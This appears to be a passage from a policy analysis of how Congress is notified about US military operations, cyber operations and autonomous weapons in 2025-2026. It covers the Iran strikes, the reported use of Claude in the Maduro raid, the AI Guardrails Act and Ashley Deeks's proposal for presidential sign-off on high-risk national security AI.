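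Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said after a classified briefing that he had seen no imminent threat to the United States and nothing to suggest that the danger from Iran was much different from two weeks earlier. Most Republicans disagreed and thought the threat justified acting quickly. Himes made his objection public only after the bombing, when it could no longer affect the decision.

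Congressional leaders got better notice before the second attack on Iran. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and the White House said it had reached seven of the eight leaders beforehand. If so, at least three Democrats heard in advance. But there is no sign that telling them changed the plan, and the operation was far larger than the one in June 2025. According to States Newsroom's *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over war in Iran* (2026), 13 American service members had died in the war by late June 2026.

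The administration therefore gave its widest notice before the one operation of the three that turned into a long war. Members who hear about a fully prepared attack shortly before it begins can do little except object or recklessly leak it.

### When the intelligence reports stopped

Members also need information after an operation, partly to check what the president tells the public. In June 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency produced an early assessment that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program but not destroyed it. Trump claimed that they had "obliterated" the sites. CNN obtained the assessment and published its conclusions.

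The White House blamed the leak of an Iran strike report on its system for sharing secrets with Congress. Shafaq News' *Trump to limit Congress access after Iran strike report leak*, relaying CNN, says the administration believed the report was leaked shortly after officials uploaded it to CAPNET, a secure platform for lawmakers. The timing gave the White House a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that a member or congressional aide was responsible. Officials then told Axios that they would limit intelligence sharing. NDTV's *After Iran Leak, White House Tightens Intel Access, Drops Tulsi Gabbard* quotes the reply of the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, that the administration had "no right to stonewall Congress on matters of national security."

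In November 2026, Reuters cited two unnamed people who said that lawmakers and their staff had briefly stopped receiving intelligence reports from the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. The reports stopped in the days after the June 2025 strikes and again after the Maduro raid. Gabbard's team had accused lawmakers of leaking. NDTV carried the Reuters story in full as *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump* (2026).

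The interruptions were short, and the claim comes from two anonymous people. The analysis of world events that Gabbard's office distributed is also different from notice of a secret operation. But both interruptions reportedly came when members most needed independent information. After the June strikes, a member without the military's damage assessment would have had only the president's description to rely on.

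The same story reports that Gabbard's office stopped briefing Congress on election threats in 2025. Jay Clayton, who became director in August 2026, has resumed those briefings, and his office said he remained committed to informing "key US government decision-makers." Reuters also quotes Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who says the administration fired her from the National Security Council staff. That month, in her Lawfare essay *After Good Faith*, Curlee (2026) called on Congress to demand answers about the treatment of the intelligence agencies.

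### What Congress did with its votes

Members who objected to these operations could do so openly, because the raid and the wars were public once they began. They relied mostly on war powers resolutions, which come in two forms. A joint resolution goes to the president, and if he vetoes it, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. A concurrent resolution needs only a majority in each chamber and does not go to the president. The 1973 law allows Congress to end hostilities by concurrent resolution, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that such measures have no legal effect unless the president has a chance to sign or veto them.

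| Date | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 27, 2025 | Senate resolution on Iran | Rejected, 47–53 |
| January 8, 2026 | Senate joint resolution on Venezuela | Advanced, with five Republicans in favor |
| January 14 | Motion to dismiss the same resolution | Adopted, 51–50 |
| May | Senate joint resolution on Iran | Advanced, 50–47 |
| June 3 and June 23 | Concurrent resolution on Iran | Passed by the House, then by the Senate, 50–48 |
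| June 24 | Further vote on the Senate's joint resolution on Iran | Blocked, 47–50 |
| July and September 24 | Second House-passed concurrent resolution on Iran | House 214–208 in favor; Senate 49–50 against |
| September and November 19 | Third House-passed concurrent resolution on Iran | House 220–204 in favor; Senate 48–51 against |

The Venezuela resolution failed after two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Todd Young, changed sides and Vice President JD Vance broke the tie. Trump had publicly attacked the Republicans who had supported it, and he and Rubio had made private calls, according to Rimmer, Barrett and Raju (2026) in *Senate GOP shields Trump from limits to his war powers in Venezuela*. Republicans argued on procedural grounds that the resolution had nothing to end, because Rubio had written that no US forces were in Venezuela, as The American Conservative's *Senate Blocks War Powers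 Resolution on Venezuela* explains. The House debated its own Venezuela resolution on January 22, but no such measure passed both chambers.

The two senators did get promises in return for their votes. Young said the administration had promised to seek approval from Congress before any major military operation in Venezuela, and that Rubio would testify to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Tim Kaine, the Democrat who sponsored the resolution, argued that the threat of a vote had produced these promises. His account is plausible, and the bargaining resembles that of 1983, when senators withheld money until Reagan revised his Nicaragua finding. But the promise to seek approval was informal. According to a memo from the House Republican Policy Committee, Rubio's letter offered to seek authorization only "circumstances permitting." He also used that qualification to defend the January raid.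 The promise covered only Venezuela, and six weeks later the administration went to war with Iran without a vote in Congress.

The June resolution on Iran was the first concurrent resolution to pass both chambers under the 1973 law, Khaleej Times' *US Senate passes war powers resolution to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump* (2026) reported. Congress had earlier passed joint resolutions to remove US forces from hostilities in Yemen in 2019 and against Iran in 2020, but Trump vetoed both. Representative Gregory Meeks, who sponsored the June resolution, insisted that it bound the president. The White House said it had "no significance," ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) reported. The next day, Senator Bill Cassidy, one of the four Republicans who had supported it, helped block a separate joint resolution, which Trump would have had to sign or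 veto. Cassidy switched hours after Trump attacked him over the first vote, according to ABC News' *In reversal, Senate votes to block war powers resolution* (2026).

Disputes about when hostilities began and ended also weakened the 60-day limit. In June, administration officials maintained that hostilities had ended in early April, within 60 days of the first strikes. In July they notified Congress that military action had restarted. Senator Thom Tillis counted 60 days from that notice and voted in September to end the war, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*. The notice gave Tillis, a wavering Republican, a date and a legal reason to change his vote, but the resolution still fell one vote short of a tie.

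Tillis went back to opposing the next measure in November. He told CBS News, in *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*, that the resolution was "just a statement from Congress" and that he preferred to use the funding process. Hawley also opposed it, arguing that the current operation did not meet the legal definition of hostilities, but he suggested he could support cutting off money for offensive operations (Hindustan Times, *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations*, 2026).

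By November 2026, Democrats were considering the same approach. Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran* that Kaine was looking to the December 11 government funding deadline. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to attach a ban on spending for offensive operations in Iran, but Senator Peter Welch warned that a ban might not be enough because the president can move money within the Pentagon. Democrats will have more votes after January 3, 2027, when they take control of both chambers. Reuters' *US Senate Republicans reject bid to limit Trump's war powers on Iran* (2026) notes that Trump's administration ignored the June resolution. A funding cutoff would be harder for Trump to ignore, but he could veto the bill that imposed it.

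### The reported use of AI in the Maduro raid

On February 13, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, in the operation to capture Maduro. To Vima (2026) republished the article, which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the military had access to Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a data company whose software the Defense Department uses widely.

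Neither the company nor the government has confirmed this. An Anthropic spokesman would not say whether anyone had used Claude in a specific operation, and the Defense Department declined to comment. Reuters said the same day that it could not immediately verify the report. Scientific American also reports that an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Anthropic's technology, but this is only indirect evidence. The question alarmed Pentagon officials, who were already in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, although Anthropic denied that it had meant to signal disapproval.

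The report is plausible, since Anthropic was the first AI developer whose model the Pentagon used in classified operations. But the Journal did not establish what Claude did. It noted that the military can use AI tools for anything from summarizing documents to controlling autonomous drones. Using a model to summarize intercepted messages before the raid would raise very different questions from using one to help choose targets during it.

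None of the notice rules that applied to the raid expressly required the administration to tell Congress about Claude. The covert action statute did not apply, and even a finding under it must name the agencies and certain outside parties involved but need not list the software they use. A war powers report must give the president's reasons for sending forces, the legal authority for doing so, and the operation's likely scope and duration, but it need not describe the tools used.

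The general duty to inform the intelligence committees comes closest to covering the use of Claude. If intelligence officers used Claude to analyze secret information, the committees could ask about it, and the agency might have to report it unprompted if the use was itself a significant intelligence activity. But the agency would first decide whether it was, and members would need to suspect that an AI model was involved before they could ask. The eight leaders could have received a full and early briefing on the raid without being told about Claude.

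## Notice to Congress of cyber operations and autonomous weapons

No notice rule clearly required the administration to tell Congress about Claude, but Congress has written rules for other kinds of military software. Since 2017 it has required the Pentagon to report certain hacking operations, the use of cyber weapons, and some decisions about weapons that can choose their own targets. The reports go to the congressional defense committees (the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers). Most are due only after the Pentagon has acted.

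### Why secret military hacking needs no finding

A military cyber operation can look just like a covert action, since the attackers want to change conditions in another country and hide who is responsible. The Pentagon could argue that such an operation was a traditional military activity and therefore exempt from the covert action rules. But a secret attack on the computers of a country at peace with the United States would have had trouble meeting the negotiators' 1991 test, which set conditions on hostilities and public acknowledgment.

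In August 2018 Congress removed most of the doubt about whether the covert action statute covers military cyber operations. Section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, now treats a clandestine military operation in cyberspace as a traditional military activity for the purposes of that statute, so the president doesn't have to sign a finding for one or report it to the intelligence committees under the statute.

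The definition of a clandestine cyber operation is broad. The president or the secretary of defense must authorize it, and the government must intend that it will not be "apparent or acknowledged publicly." This wording can cover operations that hide only the sponsor as well as those that hide the whole activity. The operation must also do one of the following:

- defend against attacks or malicious cyber activity;
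- support "information related capabilities," a military term that includes psychological operations;
- form part of a military plan that the president or the secretary approved in anticipation of hostilities, "or as directed by the President or the Secretary."

Read broadly, the last few words allow an order from either official to replace any expectation of fighting.

There is a reasonable case for the change, because military hackers may have to respond to an attack within hours and a president could not easily sign a finding for every response. Congress also made the change openly, by statute, and affirmed that the military may conduct cyber operations short of hostilities. But the exemption applies only to the military. The CIA would still need a finding if it secretly disrupted a foreign government's computers to influence that country's politics. An administration can therefore change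 which committees hear about an operation, and when, by assigning it to military hackers instead of the CIA.

In exchange for the exemption, section 394 requires the secretary of defense to brief the defense committees every quarter on the previous quarter's cyber operations, including clandestine ones, so members might not hear about a January 2 operation until April.

### What the Pentagon must report within 48 hours

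For riskier operations there is a faster rule, section 395 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, which Congress first passed in December 2017. The secretary must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation." The operation can be offensive or defensive, but its target must be a foreign terrorist organization or a country that the United States is not openly fighting. It must also have at least one of these features, at a medium or high level:

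- the estimated collateral effects,
- the likely gain or loss of intelligence,
- the probability of political retaliation,
- the probability of detection, if the military meant to stay hidden, or
- the collateral effects that actually follow.

The secretary may add other operations. Covert actions are exempt because they have their own reporting rules. Training exercises are also exempt if every affected country has consented.

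The statute does not name an outside body to check the ratings. For political retaliation, it relies on an assessment in the military's own plan for the operation. If planners rate every risk as low, the operation need only appear in the next quarterly briefing, though the secretary may choose to report it sooner.

Section 395 also does not explain how to apply the deadline to a long operation. Suppose a military team breaks into a foreign power grid in January and plants code that could cut the electricity in a future war. The deadline is 48 hours "following such operation," which suggests that the clock starts when the operation ends, and officials could argue that this one is still going on. They could also argue that the team was only preparing and did not yet intend any effect on the grid. Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that section 395 would not change the oversight of this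 kind of preparation, especially before a conventional attack. Congress rewrote the definition of a covered operation in 2021, after the article, but it still depends on what the military intends to achieve.

Section 395 excludes open warfare and borrows the word "hostilities" from the War Powers Resolution, so an administration that denies being in hostilities must report more cyber operations. During the fighting with Iran in March 2026, a cyberattack on Iranian air defenses would not have counted as sensitive. If hostilities ended in early April, as officials later maintained, a similar attack in May could have required notice within 48 hours.

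Section 396 partly fills the gap, because it has no exclusion for open wars. Every quarter, the secretary of defense must send the defense committees the combined results of legal reviews of each cyber capability that the military intends to use as a weapon. If the military then uses an approved capability as a weapon, the secretary must notify the committees within 48 hours. The quarterly results may arrive before the military uses the weapon, in time for members to raise legal objections.

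Section 396 still leaves room for disagreement. It does not define a weapon, and its 48-hour rule mentions only capabilities that a military department has approved under international law. Read literally, the rule does not cover the use of an unapproved weapon, which members of Congress would presumably most want to know about.

Under both sections, if an operation or a cyber weapon becomes public without authorization, the secretary must also ensure, as far as practicable, that the committees are notified immediately. The first notice can be by telephone, but written notice must follow within 48 hours.

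### The directive that Congress could not see

Neither section requires the Pentagon or the committees to publish the notices, so outsiders cannot readily check whether they arrive on time. The dispute over the rules for approving operations is better documented. In 2018 the first Trump administration adopted National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, a classified directive on who may approve cyber operations and how. It replaced an Obama-era process that required the president's approval for offensive and defensive operations outside US networks.

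Officials credited the new process with a significant increase in military cyber operations, according to Roll Call's *House to Trump* (2019). But the administration refused repeated requests from Congress to see the directive. Jim Langevin, the Rhode Island Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing military cyber programs, could not recall the executive branch ever withholding such a significant document.

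The complaint came from both parties. Mac Thornberry, the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said in July 2019 that the Obama administration had shared its rules and that the White House counsel had now agreed to follow that precedent. That same month, the House backed an order to hand over the directive. In December, Congress put a 30-day deadline in the annual defense act, making the directive due on January 19, 2020. C4ISRNET's *After tug of war, White House shows cyber memo to Congress* (2020) reported that members of the House committee first read it in early March.

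After reading the documents, Langevin said he was more confident that the necessary checks were in place, but he wanted the administration to measure success by more than the number of operations. He also complained that it had taken more than 17 months to get the documents. During that time, members could receive notice of individual operations without being able to check whether the right official had approved them. A covert action finding avoids part of this problem because the president must personally approve the operation.

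### How the Pentagon controls autonomous weapons

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. US policy does not ban such weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that they fall under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023.

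Designers must let the people who command and operate a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." In 2018 the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the circumstances. A commander can comply by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, then letting it choose targets within those limits without a person approving each shot.

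The military must also test the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who try to defeat it. It must repeat the tests if the system's way of operating changes, for example through machine learning. Three senior officials have to approve a covered weapon before formal development and again before fielding:

- The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times.
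- The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for development.
- The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for fielding.

The deputy secretary of defense may waive this review in cases of "urgent military need." All the officials involved work in the Pentagon, so the review does not provide a check from outside the department.

Congress has added three reporting duties since 2023. The secretary of defense must tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. An annual report, due through 2029, must cover the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Since December 2025, the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance* (2025) has also required the secretary to report each waiver within 30 days of its issue, with the reasons, a description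 of the weapon and the expected duration. The act that created this requirement also added legal reviews to the provisions on the annual report, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

The committees therefore have a right to hear about a waiver sooner than about an ordinary approval. If the three officials approve a weapon in the normal way, members may not learn of it until the next annual report. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber tools. An AI system that chose and attacked computer networks might trigger a report under section 395 or 396 after an operation, but it would not need the directive's senior review beforehand.

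*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on June 5, 2026, telling the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The rule on waivers also applies to any successor directive, but if the new version dropped the senior review, there would be no review to waive. Congress might not learn of that change until 30 days after it was made, and could restore the review only by passing a law.

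### What Senator Slotkin's bill would do

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic gave Congress a reason to consider stricter rules in 2026. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered current AI too unreliable for such weapons. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar defense contractors from working with it. Anthropic went to court on March 9 and won a preliminary injunction on March 26. On April 8 an appeals court denied its request for a stay. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026)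 described this denial as undoing the injunction. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon, but Congress had passed no law on how the department could use such models.

On March 17 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced S. 4113, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. It would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI

- to carry out the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon;
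- to monitor, track, profile or target people or groups in the United States without an individualized legal basis, or solely because of activities that the Constitution or other laws protect;
- to employ lethal force through autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision."

Slotkin argues in her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) that some military decisions are too risky and consequential to leave to machines, whatever the merits of AI. The bill allows no waiver for nuclear weapons or domestic surveillance. This goes much further than requiring notice, since a president who wanted an exception for those uses would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

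The bill's ban on autonomous killing is weaker than the press release from Senator Slotkin's office suggests. *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026) describes it as a ban on firing autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization." But the bill's text repeats the Pentagon's flexible phrase about appropriate human judgment, adds only the word "supervision," and defines neither term. Officials could decide that a commander's general order to deploy a weapon is enough. They would then need no waiver, so Congress would not be notified of one. As with covert action, whether Congress receives notice depends largely on how officials classify what they are doing.

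The bill would require other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to follow the January 25, 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive. The Pentagon could not then loosen those requirements simply by rewriting the directive.

Only the secretary of defense could waive the restrictions on autonomous weapons, and each waiver would cover one system. The secretary would first have to certify in writing to the defense committees that extraordinary circumstances affecting national security required the waiver. A waiver would last up to a year, and the secretary could renew it for up to another year. The text is unclear on whether a second renewal could follow.

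The secretary would also have to certify that the weapon's probability of producing a result "inconsistent with commander intent" did not exceed the documented error rate of trained people doing an equivalent job in equivalent conditions. This certification is more demanding than the judgment in a finding, because test results could prove it wrong.

It would also be hard to establish that a weapon makes mistakes no more often than trained operators. Suppose operators make the wrong choice in 2 percent of engagements. Even if a new weapon made no mistakes in testing, it would need about 150 independent trials to show with 95 percent confidence that its error rate was no higher than 2 percent. The bill does not set a confidence level, so the secretary could certify a weapon on much weaker evidence. The test also compares error rates rather than total harm, so a weapon that matched human accuracy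 but attacked ten times as often would make ten times as many mistakes. A weapon that correctly carried out an unlawful order could also pass the test, although other laws would still apply.

### How the waiver compares with a finding

| | Covert action finding | Waiver under current law | Waiver under S. 4113 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The president | The deputy secretary of defense | The secretary of defense personally |
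| What the official must conclude | The action is necessary for identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security | There is an urgent military need | Extraordinary circumstances require it, and the weapon errs no more often than trained people |
| When Congress learns | Normally before the action begins | Within 30 days after the waiver | Within 5 days after the waiver |
| Who learns | The intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight | The defense committees | Congress, with a certification to the defense committees |
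| How long it lasts | No fixed limit | No limit in the notice law | Up to one year, renewable for up to one year |
| Can Congress refuse? | No | No | No |

A covert action finding comes from the president rather than the secretary, and it normally requires earlier notice to Congress than a weapons waiver does. Under S. 4113, if the secretary signed a waiver on June 1 to field an autonomous weapon, troops could use it that day and Congress might not hear about it until June 6. Under current law, Congress might not hear until July 1, and a short campaign could be over by either date.

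The bill is somewhat inconsistent about timing. The secretary may issue a waiver only "if" he certifies the facts to the defense committees, which suggests that the certification must come first. But another paragraph gives him five days after issuing the waiver to notify Congress and submit the certification. A secretary who wanted to act quickly would probably rely on the five-day provision.

Notice after a waiver can still come long before anyone uses the weapon. The bill requires separate notice of waivers for formal development and for fielding, as well as notice of substantial changes to a weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment. A new weapon might spend years in development, during which the defense committees could hold hearings or cut its funding. The committees might not get this early notice, though, because the main ban applies to employing lethal force,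 and the secretary might argue that development needed no waiver as long as it followed the 2023 directive.

Members would also receive more useful information than the Gang of Eight usually does. Each notice would have to describe the weapon's test results, safeguards, intended area of use and shutdown procedures. The secretary could put details in a classified annex, but the rest would be unclassified, so staff and outside experts could examine it and members could discuss it in public. Senator Rockefeller had no such expert help when he tried to assess the NSA's surveillance program in 2003. But members who concluded that the test results were poor could still stop the weapon only through legislation or the budget.

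### The other bills and the annual defense act

Several other senators introduced bills in June 2026. Kirsten Gillibrand's S. 4656, *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (2026), would ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, according to Liang. Slotkin's nuclear ban covers only launch and detonation. Adam Schiff's S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, as well as for autonomous ones.

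A third bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, has had the most influence. It was introduced by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee and its Armed Services Committee, respectively. Its stated purposes include setting a policy of "maximizing autonomy" and requirements for reviewing and verifying weapons. The Armed Services Committee's Republican majority accepted much of it into the Senate version of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets military policy.

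| Bill | Main approach to military AI | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| S. 4113 (Slotkin) | Ban three uses, with waivers for autonomous weapons | In the Armed Services Committee at the end of August |
| S. 4656 (Gillibrand) | Rules for secure and accountable use, including a ban on nuclear targeting by AI | Sent to the same committee on June 2 |
| S. 4697 (Schiff) | Design and safety requirements | Sent to the same committee on June 8 |
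| Senate defense bill, S. 4784 | Put review, testing and human control into law | Reported by the committee on June 15 |
| House defense bill, H.R. 8800 | Tell the Pentagon to update its own directive | Approved by the House Armed Services Committee on June 5 |

The Senate defense bill would put the Pentagon's review process into statute, so a new directive could not abolish it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it. The military would have to keep records of how each system selected targets, and collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would also ban AI from making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Slotkin's text concerns the "execution" of a launch, so it could also restrict the use of AI to carry out a decision a person had already made.

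These records could help Congress as much as another notice deadline would, because they could show members how a weapon had behaved. But the Pentagon's office for operational testing would do much of the testing, and the administration proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Liang also found the Senate text less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. The House version covers many of the same issues, but in less detail and with more deference to the Pentagon.

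The Pentagon has been preparing to use autonomous weapons on a larger scale. On September 30 Hegseth ordered work toward an autonomous warfare command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president could create the command without a new law but would have to notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would also have to confirm the command's four-star leader, and the special budget powers that Hegseth wants may require legislation.

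In mid-November the House and Senate still had to agree on a final defense bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain, with disputes over total spending and the possibility of renewed military action against Iran. Negotiators were still working on the text when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* appeared. Any of these bills that has not become law by the end of the current Congress on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee under the new Democratic majority, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). He could reintroduce his proposal from a stronger position, but Trump could still veto it.

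## The proposal for presidential determinations on high-risk AI

Congress's notice rules for military software each cover a particular kind of tool, such as a cyber weapon or a weapon that picks its own targets. In July 2023 Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council, proposed a broader rule for the government's riskiest uses of AI. *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks, 2023) bases the rule on the covert action statute. The president would sign a statement authorizing each high-risk use and then inform Congress, which would have no power to refuse.

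Deeks developed the idea in her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*. Handrinos (2026) reports in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* that she still recommended presidential sign-off in a 2026 lecture. In the lecture, Deeks argued that people agree more easily on procedures than on which uses of AI to allow. She expected Congress to keep taking small steps unless a major crisis prompted something larger.

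### What the president would sign

Deeks's law would apply to high-risk national security uses of AI that existing reporting statutes do not cover. She gives four examples of the tools she has in mind:

- tools that could start an armed conflict or use nuclear weapons autonomously;
- tools that start using physical force autonomously;
- tools that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people;
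- tools that might cause dangerous international tension if an adversary discovered them.

She then generalizes from these examples that the law should focus on tools that pose a significant risk of loss of life, or whose unauthorized disclosure could foreseeably seriously damage US diplomatic or military relations. This test closely follows two of the six factors that the U.S. Code requires presidents to consider when deciding whether a new step under an existing finding is significant.

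The test works less well inside the United States. One of her examples is a tool that picks out Americans for prosecution, but such a tool might not endanger anyone's life or upset a foreign government. Congress would have to decide whether the examples or the test should control when the two conflict.

Before authorizing a covered tool, the president would sign an "AI Determination" that did five things:

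1. briefly describe the tool;
2. determine that its use is necessary to promote US national security;
3. identify the agency or agencies that may use it;
4. assess that its use would not violate the Constitution or US law;
5. conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Unlike a covert action finding, the proposed presidential determination would have to describe the technology and weigh its benefits against its risks. But its required purpose, promoting national security, is vaguer, since almost any military or intelligence tool could arguably serve it. A finding must tie an operation to identifiable foreign policy objectives.

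The timing of notice is also looser than under the covert action statute, which normally requires notice before the action begins. The president would notify certain committees "within a short period of time" after signing, but Deeks does not give a number of days or require notice before the tool is first used. After that, the president would have to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" about the tool, including significant failures and changes in how the government uses it.

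Deeks also suggests a ban on using high-risk AI to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media. The covert action statute has a similar ban, but it covers only operations intended to have that effect. Deeks would also prohibit uses with "a high likelihood" of that effect. This would stop the government from releasing a fake video abroad if Americans were very likely to see and believe it, whatever officials intended.

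The wording would need some work, because the word "policies" causes more problems for AI than for covert action. A system that recommends air strikes to the president is meant to influence US policy. Deeks expects AI to be used in the White House Situation Room before long, so she presumably does not want to ban such advice, but her text could ban it if read literally.

Deeks offers several variations. If presidential sign-off proved too slow or burdensome, cabinet-level officials could sign for their own agencies and send the determinations to the committees that oversee them. Congress could also cover more or fewer tools, or write separate laws for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay she wrote before the book appeared, Deeks argued that if Congress could not agree on a full statute, it should at least require the executive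 branch to report on its use of national security AI. She also proposed a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with a permanent staff, and urged the executive branch to review high-risk tools across agencies even if Congress passed nothing.

The book is stricter about nuclear weapons than the 2023 article. The article included tools that could use nuclear weapons autonomously among those that would need a presidential determination, which implies that a president could approve such a tool. The book would ban AI from nuclear command and control, according to Patel (2025) in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*.

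### The double black box

The book's title refers to two obstacles to oversight. The first is official secrecy: governments make many national security decisions out of public view because those decisions rely on sensitive intelligence and technology, and even most officials can see only the programs they work on. The second is that people often cannot tell how an AI system reached its answer. Modern systems use a very large number of numerical settings to turn data into recommendations, and usually no single setting corresponds to a reason a person could check.

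When an agency uses such a system in a secret program, the problems compound each other. Suppose an AI model recommends a target and the strike hits the wrong building. Members of Congress may not learn that a model was involved, so they would not know to ask about it. The officials who do know may be unable to explain why the model recommended that building.

Deeks welcomes research on making AI systems easier to explain but doubts that it will solve the problem soon, partly because a system can produce a plausible explanation that is not the real basis for its answer. Alan Rozenshtein, another law professor, objected in a podcast interview with her, *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), that people also invent reasons for what they have done, sometimes without realizing it. Deeks replied that Congress can call in the treasury secretary and ask questions until the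 answers make sense, which may be harder with a machine.

Rozenshtein also asked whether congressional oversight could make the AI system itself more transparent. "Probably not directly," Deeks said. But if members regularly asked why a system had picked one target over another, officials would have a reason to insist on systems that gave some explanation. Members could also withhold funding for a system until it reached a certain level of accuracy.

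This second route is more promising because it does not depend on understanding the model's reasoning. A committee can judge a targeting system by how often it mistakes a school for a barracks, much as people judge a new drug by its trial results without fully knowing how it works. But somebody has to test the system under realistic conditions and give the committee the results, and a determination with a brief description of the tool would not include them.

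### Responsibility, legal review and a reality check

Deeks wants the president to sign personally so that someone is clearly responsible. The Iran arms sales show why this matters, because no written finding recorded whether Reagan had approved the first shipment. With AI, more people can blame one another. In *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from the book, Deeks warns of "double unaccountability," because secrecy hides who made an error, and several people may have built, trained or supplied the system that contributed to it.

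A president who had signed a determination could not plausibly deny any knowledge of the system, but could still say that it had failed to work as advisers promised. The signature would cover the system only as it was at the time of signing. Deeks's proposal would require reports on later changes but not a new signature, so a president could be responsible for software that he never approved.

Cabinet officials would have more time than the president to study each system, and their sign-off would be closer to current policy. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI leaves accountability with agency leaders and military commanders, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. But if a cabinet secretary signed, the president could more easily deny knowing about a system that failed.

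Requiring the president's signature should also bring in lawyers early. Several administrations have had lawyers from different agencies review draft findings, and Deeks expects a similar process for AI. The history of the NSA's surveillance program supports her, since Justice Department lawyers, rather than the members of Congress who had been briefed, got it changed in 2004.

Those lawyers could read the law and study how the program worked. AI would make programs harder to study. Deeks writes that government lawyers may struggle to find out what data a contractor used to train a model, or which factors affect its predictions. In her interview with Rozenshtein, she described an experiment in which Lisa Shay and her colleagues asked 52 programmers, in three groups, to turn a speed limit into code. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and the last a detailed specification.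 When the researchers applied the programs to the same drivers, the number of tickets varied enormously. The programmers had to decide, for example, whether three seconds of speeding deserved a ticket.

The law of armed conflict is much less precise than a speed limit, so the engineers who build a targeting model must make many choices about how to apply it. A lawyer who certifies that the model is lawful would have to know what they chose and whether an update had changed any of those choices.

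Some lawyers may also be afraid to object. At a September 2025 panel on the book, Martin Lederman, a law professor at Georgetown, said that intelligence officials under Trump had to give the president the intelligence he wanted or lose their jobs. Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box* reports that he thought this prevented executive branch lawyers from serving as a check. If he is right, the legal assessment in the determination would be least reliable when a president pressed hardest for a particular answer.

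Deeks's remaining reason for notice is that members of Congress can give the executive branch a reality check. With covert action, they can ask whether an operation needs to be secret and what would happen if it were exposed, and experienced politicians are well placed to judge both. They are much less able to judge whether an image recognition system works in bad weather, and would need expert help to ask good questions about it.

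### Patel's objections

Faiza Patel, who codirects the Brennan Center's program on liberty and national security, thought reporting to Congress would improve on the status quo. But in her review of the book, she questioned whether the notice rules for wars and covert actions could work for AI. Those rules are designed for separate, identifiable actions. An AI system that supports battlefield commanders may run continuously, so Congress would have to specify which decisions or incidents it wanted to hear about.

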